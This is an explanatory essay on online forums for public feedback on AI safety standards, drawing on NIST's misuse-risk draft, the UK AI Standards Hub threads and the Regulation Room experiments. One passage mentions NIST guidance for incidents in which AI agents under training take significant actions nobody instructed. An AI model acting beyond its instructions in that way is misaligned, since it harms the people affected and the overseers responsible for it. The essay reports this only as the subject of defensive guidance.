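# Community forums for public feedback on AI safety standards, and the problems of moderating them

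## What is a community forum for AI safety standards, and what is it meant to add?

A community forum for AI safety standards is an online space where anyone who registers can discuss a standard, or a draft of one, with other people. The organisation that writes the standard usually hosts the forum, hoping that discussion will give it better advice than it would otherwise get. The older way to consult the public is to publish a draft, set a deadline and collect separate written submissions, which people address to the drafter without discussing them with each other.

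Bodies in the UK and the US have opened such forums for AI, but there is little direct evidence of what the forums achieved. Much of the measured evidence comes from online consultations on other kinds of rules.

### Standards, guidance and the people who write them

An AI safety standard is a published set of requirements or recommended practices for making or using AI systems safely. A standard that contains only recommendations is called guidance, and a company can ignore it without breaking any rule. Standards that contain requirements are also usually voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them.

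In the United States, the main government author of AI safety standards is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce. Its AI unit has changed its name twice. It began as the U.S. AI Safety Institute, and NIST records that the Secretary of Commerce re-established it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which follows the vocabulary that an executive order of 29 September 2026 prescribed, according to NIST's *Super intelligence*. The unit still helps to write guidelines on the security of AI systems and to develop voluntary industry standards, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

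Other groups besides the government also write AI standards and guidance. The international standards organisations ISO and IEC wrote ISO/IEC 42001 on how an organisation should manage its AI. The Frontier Model Forum (2024), an industry body of large AI developers, develops its own practices and has commented on NIST's. Open-source groups write guidance too, typically in a shared online document to which volunteers propose changes.

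Voluntary documents can become binding in practice, which is why firms comment on them. Procurement is the clearest example. Federal contractors must implement SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, under government purchasing rules and under FedRAMP, the scheme that clears cloud services for federal use, according to Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*. Legislators can also give voluntary documents legal weight. Colorado's original AI Act recognised NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as the basis for a defence in court, although the state repealed and replaced that statute in 2026, according to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) expects that NIST's draft profile on AI and cybersecurity could become a de facto benchmark for regulators, federal agencies and plaintiffs, even if no law requires them to use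 it. That is a forecast by lawyers who advise on compliance, but the adoption of SP 800-53 makes it plausible.

### One draft, from publication to the present

NIST's guidelines on misuse risk (AI 800-1) are one example of where the public can comment. They cover dual-use foundation models, which are large, general-purpose AI models that can perform tasks that seriously threaten security or public health, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon, or that someone could easily modify to do so. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had called for such guidelines.

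NIST released the initial public draft, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), on 26 July 2024 and took comments until 9 September, as Akin Gump's *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources* (2024) noted at the time. The formal invitation, NIST's *Request for Comments on the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's Draft Document* (2024), came out in the government's official journal on 8 August. So a reader who followed NIST's own announcements had 45 days, and one who waited for the official notice had 32. (Some NIST texts have an earlier stage. With NIST's *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*, the agency put out a preliminary draft first and planned to use the comments to write the initial public one.)

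One of the submissions came from a network of researchers at Harvard. The GETTING-Plurality Research Network's *GETTING-Plurality Public Comment on U.S. AI Safety Institute Guidance* is a good specimen of a docket comment, meaning a separate written submission that someone sends to the drafting body during a fixed comment period, without discussion among commenters. The network praised the draft and then went through it by objective and practice number. Its main complaints were these:

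- The draft hardly dealt with open models, which developers release for anyone to download. Advice on preventing model theft, under Objective 3, matters less for a model that is free to take.
- Three of the practices (2.1, 3.2 and 5.3) left developers to set their own risk thresholds, and the network expected market pressure to push those judgements towards optimism. It wanted NIST to define acceptable thresholds more closely.
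- Developers should publish criteria for deployment well in advance, including "tripwires" that would block or reverse a release.
- Protection for employees who report safety problems, in Practice 6.3, should start before deployment, and companies should document how they told staff about it.
- Developers should report misuse quickly to the authorities and to the institute itself.

The network also asked for named benchmarks and worked case studies, so that a developer could put the advice into practice.

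Other organisations raised some of the same points without referring to the Harvard text. RAND's *A Response to NIST AI 800-1* (2024) also asked for more specific recommendations on risk thresholds and on bounty programs, which pay outsiders to find flaws. ITIF's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) requested an incident reporting mechanism. But SIIA, a trade association for the software industry, stressed how poorly anyone can yet measure misuse risk, and proposed that NIST label practices "aspirational" where it had no technical guidance to offer. This conflicts with the requests for more specific thresholds, since a threshold is of little use if nobody can measure whether a model has crossed it. Harvard's researchers might have had a reply, but the docket gave them no place to make it, and NIST's staff had to settle the matter by themselves.

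NIST published the second draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* on 15 January 2025. *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, also from NIST, credits feedback from more than 70 experts in industry, academia and civil society. The second draft added appendices on model evaluation, chemical and biological misuse, and cyber misuse, and adapted the guidelines for developers of open models. Its Objective 3 is to protect the model from unauthorised access "(if necessary)".

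That last change fits the Harvard network's point about theft, but NIST's announcement did not tie any revision to a particular comment, so it does not show whether the network prompted this one. The AI Alliance, which had sent its own response in September 2024, has since claimed that NIST adopted many of its recommendations. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) was more careful, welcoming several changes "aligned with our earlier feedback". The record shows that NIST revised the text after hearing from the public, but gives much weaker evidence of which comments influenced the changes.

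A second comment period closed on 15 March 2025, the deadline given in NIST's *Guidelines* (2024), the institute's list of its guidance. NIST's AI news list of 24 November 2026 included the announcement of the second draft and later documents in the same series, AI 800-3 and AI 800-4, but no final version of AI 800-1. It therefore still appears to be a draft, about twenty months after comments closed. Politics may be part of the reason, since President Trump rescinded the 2023 executive order in the same month that the second draft appeared. A delay this long isn't inevitable, as NIST took three other documents from draft to final text between April and July 2024.

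### Four ways to consult

On this route, the public could comment twice, each time only to NIST. Besides docket comments, a drafting body can use three other channels, all of which let participants reply to each other. In a community forum, they do this in public. An expert working group limits the discussion to specialists whom the host has admitted. In sampled deliberation, an organiser picks a group that resembles a population, briefs its members, and has them discuss the question before they give their views.

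| Channel | Who may enter | Can participants answer each other? | What the drafter receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docket comments | Anyone, until the deadline | No | Separate documents that staff must compare themselves |
| Community forum | Anyone who registers | Yes, in public | Threads, in which a point comes with the replies and corrections it drew |
| Expert working group | People or organisations the host admits | Yes, usually in meetings | Specialist advice, often on particular passages |
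| Sampled deliberation | People the organiser selects to resemble a population | Yes, after a briefing | The considered views of a cross-section, with their reasons |

Meta uses the name "Community Forum" for deliberation among a sample of people, not for a space that anyone may join. Broxmeyer's *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* describes representative groups who debate with each other and with experts. The Frontier Model Forum isn't a community forum either, despite its name.

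With docket comments, the drafter has to connect one commenter's arguments to another's. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations*, by Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, does this for the replies to a NIST request about the security of AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. Commenters may not see what the others wrote. When CAISI asked for emailed comments on a draft about testing language models, it said in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that it did not plan to publish them.

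Expert groups suit subjects that few people know enough about to help with, or that those who do can't discuss freely. NIST acknowledged in its second draft that information about chemical and biological weapons risks may be closely guarded, which makes it poorly suited to a public thread.

In practice the channels overlap. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) is a docket comment, but it is based partly on studies that involved a working group of 20 people from AI laboratories, industry, academia and civil society. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST also plans a standing "community of interest" on AI incidents, which would exchange lessons and inform future publications. It could resemble a forum, depending on who may join.

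### What counts as good input

To ask whether a forum improves the input, one needs a notion of good input that applies equally to a forum post and a formal letter. Four tests will do:

1. Relevance to the text. The contribution bears on something the drafter could change, such as a definition, a recommended practice or an omission.
2. Reasons or evidence. The contributor explains why the change would help, and ideally supports the claim with data, a case or experience.
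3. Information the drafter lacked. The drafter learns something from it.
4. Range of affected people heard. The contributions, taken together, come from the different sorts of people whom the standard will affect.

The Harvard submission does very well on relevance because it ties most of its requests to a numbered objective or practice. It gives reasons throughout but little evidence. For instance, its warning that developers will underrate their own risks is based on a general appeal to history, with no specific case. The third test is harder to judge from outside. NIST's staff surely knew that open models existed, but they may not have noticed that their draft read as if every model were closed, and pointing that out would count as new information. A single research network could not pass the fourth test alone.

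A more recent NIST text shows how input can fall short on that fourth test even when the contributors are well qualified. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which NIST wrote with two federal security agencies, NSA and CISA, sets out voluntary practices for cases in which AI agents under training or evaluation take significant actions that nobody instructed. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, feedback came from a task group within NIST's consortium. NIST had planned that group for organisations that develop and evaluate highly capable agents. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents*, an executive at Mitiga, a security company, objected that about half of the incidents AI laboratories had disclosed reached an outside party, and that none of those outsiders was training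 or evaluating an agent at the time. The guidance is mainly for organisations that do. The executive's company sells security, and NIST had earlier held a workshop for more than 400 people, including civil society, so the range of contributors was wider than the task group. Still, people affected by a runaway agent have an obvious stake in the guidance, and a group of developers and evaluators is badly placed to speak for them.

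A high number of posts does not by itself meet any of the four tests. A post that repeats an earlier one adds as much to the count as a post that corrects a definition. The count doesn't even establish range, because ten people can write five hundred posts. Drafters don't ask for volume either. In its request on testing language models, CAISI asked about missing practices, errors, unclear passages and terms that needed a definition, and one well-informed reader can point out any of these. A large turnout does show that people care about the subject, which a drafter may want to know, but it doesn't help with the wording.

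### The case for a forum, and the case against

Supporters of forums argue that discussion can produce better input than separate comments because participants can respond to one another. If the Harvard network and the software association had met in a thread, one side could have asked how a developer is supposed to apply a threshold it can't measure, and the other could have proposed a rough measure or conceded the point. NIST would then have received the objection and the response together. Mistakes can also come to light sooner, since another reader may correct a commenter who has misread a practice the same day, before the commenter writes ten pages based on the error. Newcomers, such as a small company or a charity with no policy staff, can see what a useful contribution looks like, ask what a term means, and post one paragraph about their own experience. These are reasons to expect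 better input from discussion, but they don't show that forums produce it.

The drawbacks of a forum are noise, cost and domination by the most active participants. Threads drift away from the draft, and a useful correction may sit under forty posts about whether anyone should build AI at all. The drafting body has to pay for people to sort posts, answer questions and deal with abuse for as long as the forum stays open, whereas a docket closes on a set date. An open forum also favours people with the most time. A determined hobbyist can reply to everything, and so can an employee whose company has an interest in the wording. This is one way to capture a standard, meaning to steer it towards some participants' interests and away from its public purpose. Others may then stop posting, and the drafter can easily mistake their silence for agreement. Separate comments reduce this problem a little,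 because they aren't part of a thread that a few people can dominate.

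## Which forums have AI standards bodies opened, and who has used them?

The UK's AI Standards Hub has run the best-documented community forum for AI standards since October 2022, and anyone can read its threads without an account. NIST opened a channel on Slack, a workplace chat service, in August 2025. The European Commission, an open-source group and a web standards body have tried comparable spaces. The evidence in this section comes from AI forums rather than consultations on other rules, but it is only descriptive, consisting of counts of user accounts, one small survey and forum posts.

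### The UK AI Standards Hub

The Alan Turing Institute, a research institute for data science and AI, led the Hub's pilot. It set up the Hub with the British Standards Institution (BSI), the national standards body, and the National Physical Laboratory, the national authority on measurement. The Hub keeps a database of standards, trains people to understand them, and tries to get more people involved in writing them, but doesn't produce any itself.

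There seemed to be demand for this. Before the launch, the partners held six roundtables and surveyed more than 300 people. The AI Standards Hub reported that these people considered AI standards highly relevant to their goals and were very interested in helping develop them, though most had very little experience with standards work.

The AI Standards Hub's launch event on 12 October 2022 drew 1,024 people, 916 of them online. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) provided about £1.3 million of seed funding for the six-month pilot that followed. *AI Standards Hub Evaluation 2023* (Taylor, Caeiro and Pagnacco, 2023) reports that by the end of the pilot users had created 869 accounts and the database held 346 standards. The funding also paid for the database, training, events and research, so the cost of a forum alone can't be inferred from it.

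AI Standards Hub account holders can follow a standard, get a notice when its draft opens for public comment, and message other users. The Hub's *Four interactive features to help you make the most of the AI* explains that each standard in the database also has its own discussion thread at the bottom of its page. The Hub's *Forums* lists two general forums with three topics each, and the Hub promises more if the community asks for them.

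DSIT commissioned Taylor and colleagues at the consultancy Oxford Information Labs to evaluate the pilot. They judged it very favourably. In the finding most relevant to the forum, 82.4% of survey respondents called the Hub a good place to collaborate and share knowledge on AI standards.

But only 29 people, or 3.34% of account holders, answered the survey. Taylor and colleagues advised caution because a few answers can shift the percentages a lot in such a small sample, and because people who had lost interest in the Hub were less likely to reply. Probably even fewer people answered this question. Respondents clearly skipped some questions, since others in the same survey had 24, 25 or 28 answers, and no whole number of people out of 29 gives 82.4% (24 would be 82.8%). Fourteen out of 17 does, so the finding may rest on the answers of only fourteen people.

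It also covers much more than the threads. Respondents rated "community and collaboration" as the most important part of the Hub's work, but that category includes webinars and workshops as well as online discussion. Some respondents asked the Hub to open up comments and coordinate interactive discussions, although the site already has a comment thread for every standard. They may not have noticed the threads, or may have found them unused.

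DSIT also interviewed 16 participants, who were mostly enthusiastic and particularly praised the database and the training. The answers probably reflect some politeness, since DSIT had funded the Hub and conducted both the survey and the interviews itself. But the praise for the database is consistent with its use, since people searched it more than 6,000 times during the pilot.

### What people wrote in the threads

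The threads are better evidence of use than the survey. The counts below are minimums because they come from stored copies of the Hub's pages, which may lack some posts.

In one thread, the AI Standards Hub's *What trustworthy AI characteristics would you like to see the hub focus*, the Hub asked members what its work should cover after explainability, safety and the measurement of uncertainty. It also asked what difficulties they had and how it could help. A copy from July 2026 shows four replies:

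- One person wanted more on responsible uses of AI and on including everyone whom a system affects.
- Another wanted people to share good practice in making code more trustworthy.
- A third recommended AI TRiSM, a framework for managing AI trust, risk and security that the research firm Gartner promotes, as a way to enforce standards. This person had written a company's principles for responsible AI and asked how to get more involved with the Hub.
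- The last reply complained that some very large vendors can't explain how the AI features in their products work. The poster's organisation had written its own questions for vendors, and the poster wanted vendors to align their products with a central set of standards.

The last of the four replies is the most useful, since it describes a real problem from a buyer's experience and how one organisation deals with it. The third reply may be from the same person, as both mention responsible AI principles that the poster's organisation had adopted, but the copy doesn't include names. None of the replies proposes a change to a particular standard, understandably, since the Hub had asked about its own programme. None reads like an answer from staff, even to the person who had offered to get involved.

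Other general questions on the AI Standards Hub drew less discussion. In *What challenges do you face in using standards?*, one person asked for a database comparing how different standards define the same terms. In an August 2026 copy of *Safety, security and resilience*, the only reply pointed readers to a government study of AI and product safety. In a welcome thread, the Hub also asked members what they wanted to discuss and promised to choose later topics from their suggestions. A copy from March 2026, more than three years after the launch, shows no suggestions.

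The thread closest to a conversation is the AI Standards Hub's *What challenges do you face in participating in standards development?*, which has four replies from two people, Jon and Frank. Jon began with a notice about a draft open for comment. Frank, whose organisation works in education and recruitment technology, wrote that a lack of control over algorithms was holding it back from developing standards. Jon asked whether people in other sectors had the same difficulty, and whether better risk management, as described in ISO/IEC 23894, might help. Frank thought it might but said the problem was bigger.

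A forum allows questions like Jon's, which a docket doesn't. It was hard to tell from Frank's first post what he wanted from a standard, and Jon tried to find out. But Frank's second post was nearly as general as his first, nobody from another sector answered, and the thread stopped.

These were all open-ended questions, so a thread about an actual draft is a fairer test. ISO/IEC 42001, the standard on how organisations manage their AI, was out for public comment in the winter of 2022–23, during the pilot. The thread for it, the AI Standards Hub's *Information Technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system*, has two posts after the automatic invitation to share thoughts. In the first, Jon announced a last call for comments, which people had to submit on BSI's website by 2 January 2023. In the second, someone called Tim wrote that the UK comment period had closed that week but that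 he could still send people the forms. Neither post discusses the draft. (In the other thread Jon had given the closing date as 10 January, so anyone who read both had two deadlines to choose from.)

So the thread directed people to a separate process, in which they sent docket comments to BSI through another account on another site. It may have done this well. Taylor and colleagues recorded 793 clicks from the Hub to the BSI site that housed draft standards during the pilot. If even a small share of those visitors commented, the Hub improved the range of people heard without hosting any discussion, but we can't tell from the evaluation's click count how many did.

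Later copies suggest that few people posted in the threads after the pilot. The AI Standards Hub's topic lists count the people who have posted in each thread as "voices", and one voice normally means that the thread contains only the opening prompt. In May 2026 the Hub listed ten threads on individual standards, each with one voice, but this alone is weak evidence because all ten were less than two weeks old.

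The threads about events are more informative, since many had been open for a year or more. The lists that the AI Standards Hub showed in January 2026 and in June contain ten different threads. Eight had only one participant, one had two and one had four. One of the eight, about a consultation session on a draft European standard for securing AI (ETSI EN 304 223), still had one participant after eight months. In the same month, the front page of the Hub's topic archive consisted entirely of automatic prompts to "share your thoughts".

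### NIST's Slack channel

Unlike the Hub, NIST's channel includes the people who are writing the text. They are drafting a set of "overlays" for SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls. An overlay adapts the catalogue to a particular kind of system. NIST plans overlays for generative AI assistants, predictive AI, single AI agents, groups of agents, and the developers of AI systems.

The project began as Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS). On 20 October 2026 NIST renamed it Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS), to follow the executive order of 29 September. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* notes that documents already published keep their old wording, so both names appear.

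NIST welcomes "all interested parties" to the channel, which they join by filling in a Google form and accepting a code of conduct. It offers them updates, discussions with the project's lead investigators and other members, and the chance to give feedback while the work is under way. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* announced the channel to the community around the agency's Cybersecurity Framework Profile for AI, so the first people to hear of it already followed NIST's work.

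Members have had two documents to discuss:

1. A concept paper, which NIST released with the channel on 14 August 2025. NIST wanted to know whether its proposed cases matched how organisations really use AI and which overlays it should write first, as Waters (2025), in *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems*, reported at the time.
2. An annotated outline of the overlay for predictive AI, which NIST released on 8 January 2026, six days before a workshop. People who wanted NIST to consider their points for the first public draft had until 13 February.

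People could also send feedback on both documents by email. According to Waters, NIST planned to publish a draft of the first overlay in fiscal year 2026, which ended on 30 September. On 2 December 2026 the project page still listed nothing later than the January outline, so the draft appears to be late. The channel has therefore been running for well over a year without a full draft to discuss.

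NIST doesn't treat posts in the channel as official records. Under its code of conduct, Slack is for collaboration, not for storing NIST records, and an opinion posted about a NIST record isn't itself a record. NIST does archive and monitor messages, but to catch sensitive data. Slack has no obligation to keep an account's data after the account ends, so a member who wants a lasting copy of an important point would do well to email it too.

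This informality lets an engineer ask a half-formed question without having the employer's lawyers approve a formal submission, and it lets NIST's staff think aloud in return. It also makes the channel hard to study, because people who haven't joined can't read the posts, whereas anyone can read the Hub's threads. Neither NIST's project page nor the channel's own page gives a membership figure or connects a change in the overlays with anything a member wrote, so the public record doesn't show whether the channel is busy and useful or nearly silent.

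### Other attempts in Europe, the US and on GitHub

Several years earlier, in 2018, the European Commission set up the European AI Alliance, an online platform for anyone interested in AI policy, while an expert group was drafting ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI. The group released its draft that December, people could discuss it on the platform and send in comments, and the final guidelines appeared in April 2019. This came much closer to testing whether discussion changes a text than the Hub's general questions did, because there was one prominent draft, a deadline and a known group of authors. However, the group received formal comments over the same weeks, so changes in the final version weren't necessarily caused by the discussion.

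The European Commission now hosts the Apply AI Alliance, which it describes as a forum for discussing all aspects of AI and its effects on the economy and society. Posts from 2026 cover employees who use ChatGPT at work, artificial superintelligence, AI as a space for personal reflection, and cognitive warfare. One post on Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which covers human oversight, objects that most discussions treat oversight as a box to tick when a model is validated. That post could interest someone drafting a standard on oversight, but they would have to find it among essays on many other subjects. A forum not organised around a specific text can evidently attract writers, though their posts may be of little use to a standards body.

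NIST took a more structured approach in June 2023, when it called for volunteers to join a public working group on generative AI. The group contributed to NIST's profile of generative AI risks, one of the three documents that NIST took from draft to final text in 2024. It was between a community forum and an expert working group, since members of the public could volunteer but NIST gave them a defined task. NIST thanked the group as a whole in the final profile, which confirms that its members took part but doesn't show which passages came from their discussions.

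Feedback is easier to trace where people edit the text directly. The AI Alliance, an association of companies, universities and other organisations that promotes open AI (and has no connection with the Commission's forums), publishes its AI Trust and Safety User Guide on GitHub, a website where programmers keep and revise shared files. *How to Contribute to the AI Trust and Safety User Guide* (2024) invites outsiders to start a discussion, report an issue, send an email, or submit a "pull request", a proposed change to the wording. Every page of the guide has a link for proposing changes. Anyone can compare the old and new versions, and an editor accepts or rejects the change.

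Unlike docket comments and chat channels, a pull request requires the contributor to say exactly what the text should be, and the site records who proposed the words and whether they went in. But the method suits some contributions better than others. The AI Alliance recommends it for typos and similar small edits, while much of the guide's content came from organisations that hold the copyright in it. People who have never used GitHub may also find it forbidding, which matters if the aim is to hear from more than just programmers.

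The AI Alliance lists seven versions of the guide, from May 2024 to November 2025, so its editors kept working on it. The version history gives only numbers and dates, which don't show how much of the work came from outside contributors.

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes technical standards for the web, lets people start community groups that don't require W3C membership. In December 2021, five people backed a group to explore standards, requirements and metrics for trustworthy AI, which was enough support to launch it. The group still had to choose a chair when it launched. It closed on 7 April 2023, less than sixteen months after someone first proposed it, according to W3C's *Trustworthy AI Community Group*.

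### Why forums stay empty

The response to NIST's Cybersecurity Framework Profile for AI suggests that many people care about AI standards and will comment when asked about a draft. NIST released a preliminary draft in December 2025 and received more than 1,400 comments on it, according to NIST (2026). One organisation can send dozens of comments, so this isn't a count of people. This also isn't a controlled comparison with the Hub, because NIST held a workshop on the draft and its subject is broader than most of those on the Hub.

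Most of the Hub's general questions were not tied to a draft, so answers could at best influence which webinars the Hub held next. The thread on ISO/IEC 42001 did have a draft, but people still didn't discuss it. The comments that counted were the ones on BSI's site, and a busy specialist who had already reported a mistake there had no obvious reason to repeat it in the thread. Whether people use a thread seems to depend on whether their posts can reach the people changing the text.

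Deadlines matter because people put off anything they can do next month. The Hub's general questions have stayed open for years. Both posts in the ISO/IEC 42001 thread were about the closing date, so even there the deadline prompted people to write.

Whether people post may also depend on whether they expect an answer. The AI Standards Hub promised to draw on members' suggestions but did not promise replies, and potential contributors can see that the person who asked how to get involved seems not to have received one in the thread. The Hub made a better offer when it collected questions for a webinar on explainable AI, where the chairs and editors of three standards were going to speak and take members' questions. That thread attracted at least one question. NIST's channel similarly puts members in touch with the lead investigators, which is a good reason to expect more from it than from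 the Hub's threads, though its posts aren't open to inspection.

Standards documents put people off. One interviewee from civil society told DSIT that standards organisations give newcomers no introduction to their "very boring documents", so only people with particular skills take part. Others called the system "impenetrable". One thread that the Hub opened in 2026 is on statistical methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks, part 3 of a series. Few people in Britain could comment usefully on that, and some of them are probably on the committee already. Training can widen participation a little, and private-sector respondents said that the Hub's training interested them more than its other activities.

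Finally, the Hub spread its 869 account holders across threads for 346 standards. That is about two and a half people per thread, and most people on any website read without posting. Two people interested in the same draft could easily have visited its page months apart and each found it empty. During the pilot, the Hub recommended only four standards to its members for comment while their drafts were open. If it had concentrated on discussing those four, with someone from the drafting committee there to reply, its members would have had a much better chance of meeting each other.

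## Does open discussion produce better input than separate written comments?

The threads on the UK's AI Standards Hub contain too little discussion to show whether discussion improves advice. The best-documented test, from outside AI, is Regulation Room, a website where researchers at Cornell University let people discuss proposed US federal rules. Truck drivers, travellers with disabilities and mortgage borrowers used it to tell regulators things that seldom reach them through the usual written comments. But the researchers gave these people so much other help that it is hard to tell how much the discussion contributed.

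### What separate comments yield

Before a US federal agency adopts a regulation, it usually has to publish the proposal and accept docket comments, typically for 60 days or more. By law it must consider every comment, and it must answer the relevant ones when it adopts the rule. Organizations that issue voluntary guidance generally have no such duty. Anyone may comment, but *Rulemaking 2.0* (Farina and Newhart, 2013) says that those who do so effectively are mainly large corporations and trade and professional associations.

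Experienced commenters send long, detailed documents, often in the last day or so of the comment period. They rarely address each other's claims unless the agency adds a second period for replies. The agency receives plenty of reasons and evidence, but if two trade associations give conflicting estimates of a rule's cost, its staff have to work out for themselves which to believe.

Officials expect much less from everyone else. Before the consultation on truck logs, the Department of Transportation (DOT) predicted that few drivers and small trucking firms would comment, and that those who did would mostly say whether they supported the rule or predict harm without evidence. For its rule on accessible airports and travel websites, it expected either a few vague comments from individual travellers or, if an advocacy group organised a campaign, a large number of near-identical emails. The department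 based these predictions on experience with earlier dockets rather than on a count of comments.

The evidence on AI is more limited but looks similar. Research groups, think tanks and a trade association sent NIST detailed comments on its misuse guidelines, and their advice on risk thresholds conflicted. But these were only a handful of the comments NIST received, and organisations that publish their comments may write better ones than those that don't. Comment counts are even less informative. NIST's figure of more than 1,400 for its AI cybersecurity profile doesn't show how many gave a reason or proposed new wording.

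Some scholars think that agencies should pay more attention to short statements of opinion. Nina Mendelson, a law professor, argues that many rules involve a choice between values as well as a judgement of facts, so officials should take account of the values that citizens express. Farina, Newhart and Heidt (2014), in *Rulemaking vs. Democracy*, disagree. They distinguish four kinds of preference:

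- Spontaneous preferences are reactions from someone who hasn't thought about the issue.
- Group-framed preferences follow the lead of an organisation that the person trusts.
- Informed preferences come after a person has considered the facts and the arguments on both sides.
- Adaptive preferences are informed ones that the person has adjusted to legal and practical limits and to other people's claims.

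An election gives all four kinds of preference the same weight, but a regulator has to give reasons for its decision, and it can't tell from a two-line comment which kind it is reading. It also can't assume that the people who commented are typical of the public. Farina and colleagues conclude that more participation is worth seeking only when it comes from people whom agencies rarely hear, when it contains relevant experience or considered views, and when its likely value exceeds the cost of obtaining it.

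This is convincing for most of what an AI safety standard contains, such as definitions and testing methods, but less so for the level of risk the standard should tolerate. Experts can estimate how likely a model is to help a criminal, but their expertise doesn't settle how much of that risk other people should have to bear. Even on that question, a drafter would learn more from people who had thought about it than from a count of first reactions.

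### Why most people don't comment

Economists have a standard explanation for why so few ordinary people take part. A rule may cost millions of people a little and a few companies a lot, so only the companies find it worth hiring someone to write a comment. Farina and Newhart think this is only part of the answer, because it doesn't fit the truckers. Many of them believed that the proposed rule would put small operators out of business, which is a strong reason to write. The researchers found three other barriers:

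- Unawareness. Agencies announce proposals in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, which few drivers or small firms read. News reports about a proposal often don't mention that the public can comment on it.
- Low participation literacy, meaning that people don't know that they can take part or how to do it effectively. Most Americans have only voted or answered opinion polls, which don't require reasons, and many newcomers treat a comment as another vote.
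- Information overload. The notice on truck logs ran to 95 manuscript pages, in prose suited to someone finishing college or starting graduate school, and the analysis of costs and benefits took more than 170 further pages. The two mortgage notices came to 773.

A later paper, *Democratic Deliberation in the Wild* (Farina, Kong and colleagues, 2014), added fatigue and cynicism as a motivational barrier. People who expect officials to ignore them have little reason to read 95 pages before commenting.

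A plain discussion board would remove none of these barriers. People would still have to hear about it, understand what the drafter needs and get through the draft. This may be another reason the Hub's threads stayed so quiet. The Hub gave members a place to talk, but the documents were as hard to read as before.

### How Regulation Room worked

Regulation Room began because DOT officials had difficulty setting up a blog about their own proposed rules, according to *Rulemaking 2.0* (Farina, Newhart and colleagues, 2011). Cornell researchers ran the site independently of the government, with funding from sources including the National Science Foundation, Google and, for one rule, DOT itself. The agencies helped choose the rules and publicised the site in their official notices.

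For each rule, the team went through five steps:

1. It worked out who would feel the effects of the rule but was unlikely to comment, and tried to reach them through associations, bloggers, trade publications and online advertisements. The messages told people how the rule would affect them and that the agency had to consider what they said.
2. It cut the official documents down to between six and ten short posts in plain language. Links led to the full text for anyone who wanted it, and a glossary explained unfamiliar terms.
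3. It divided each post into sections and required people to attach each comment to one of them. The explanation appeared on the left of the screen and the comments on the right, where other users could reply.
4. Students with training in facilitation asked commenters for reasons, details and possible solutions.
5. It wrote a summary of the discussion, asked participants to check it and filed it as a formal comment. For the mortgage rule, the forum closed about a week before the official deadline to leave time for this, as CFPB's *Your chance to weigh in on mortgage servicing* explained to the public.

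At first the team let people comment on every paragraph, but it got better results from longer sections that each dealt with one theme. It also found that users tended to put all their comments under the first section unless they saw an index at the top. When comments are in the right place, the drafter's staff can find everything people said about one provision without reading the whole discussion. The team also wrote guides to effective commenting, but these attracted less than 2% of page views, so it couldn't rely on instructions alone.

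Users generally couldn't vote on proposals or on each other's comments. In 2009, the White House had shown the risk of voting when it let the public suggest, discuss and vote on ideas for more open government. *Designing an Online Civic Engagement Platform* (Farina, Epstein and colleagues, 2014) reports that the most popular ideas included releasing President Obama's birth certificate, legalising marijuana and disclosing information about UFOs. Several agencies then tried the same software, and some gave it up because the suggestions weren't worth the work of sorting and answering them. Those sites were also open to everyone and allowed discussion, so openness and discussion aren't enough to produce good input.

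One objection to the plain-language summaries is that their writers influence what participants think the issues are. Farina and colleagues accept this but answer that there is no neutral alternative, since offering only the official documents excludes everyone who can't get through them. They also rely on the links to let readers check the original. Their answer is reasonable when outsiders write the summary, but a standards body summarising its own draft might, even unintentionally, leave out the passage that most deserved criticism.

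### What truckers, travellers and borrowers contributed

In 2011 DOT's truck safety agency proposed that most commercial vehicles use electronic recorders instead of paper logs to track driving and rest hours. More than eight million drivers would have had to use them. Regulation Room received 5,328 visitors during the consultation, of whom 104 registered and 72 contributed. Three-quarters of the commenters, about 54 people, said they had never taken part in a federal rulemaking before. That is a tiny number compared with eight million, but Farina and Newhart reply that they aimed to add a missing perspective, not to maximise turnout.

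The drivers mainly contributed knowledge of how their industry works. Many traced unsafe driving to causes that a recorder wouldn't address, such as large carriers that pay by the mile and shippers who keep drivers waiting for hours at the loading dock. Some acknowledged that the agency probably couldn't regulate these causes, but it still needed to know about them because they affect how much good a recorder can do. The comments also showed that drivers objected to more than cost and privacy. An earlier rule had imposed recorders on flagrant violators of the driving limits, so drivers with clean records felt the government was treating them as lawbreakers.

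DOT's other 2011 proposal was to make airport check-in kiosks and most airline and travel websites accessible to people with disabilities. Prominent disability rights organisations strongly supported accessible kiosks. Some travellers with disabilities who commented on Regulation Room disagreed, because they needed help from a person at the airport and feared that airlines would employ fewer staff if the kiosks improved. An agency that had heard only from the organisations could easily have missed this disagreement. It's less clear that the travellers changed anything. In the preamble to the rule, *Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability in Air Travel*, DOT defined its aim as letting passengers with disabilities use websites and kiosks as conveniently and independently as everyone else, but these travellers had ranked greater independence below human help.

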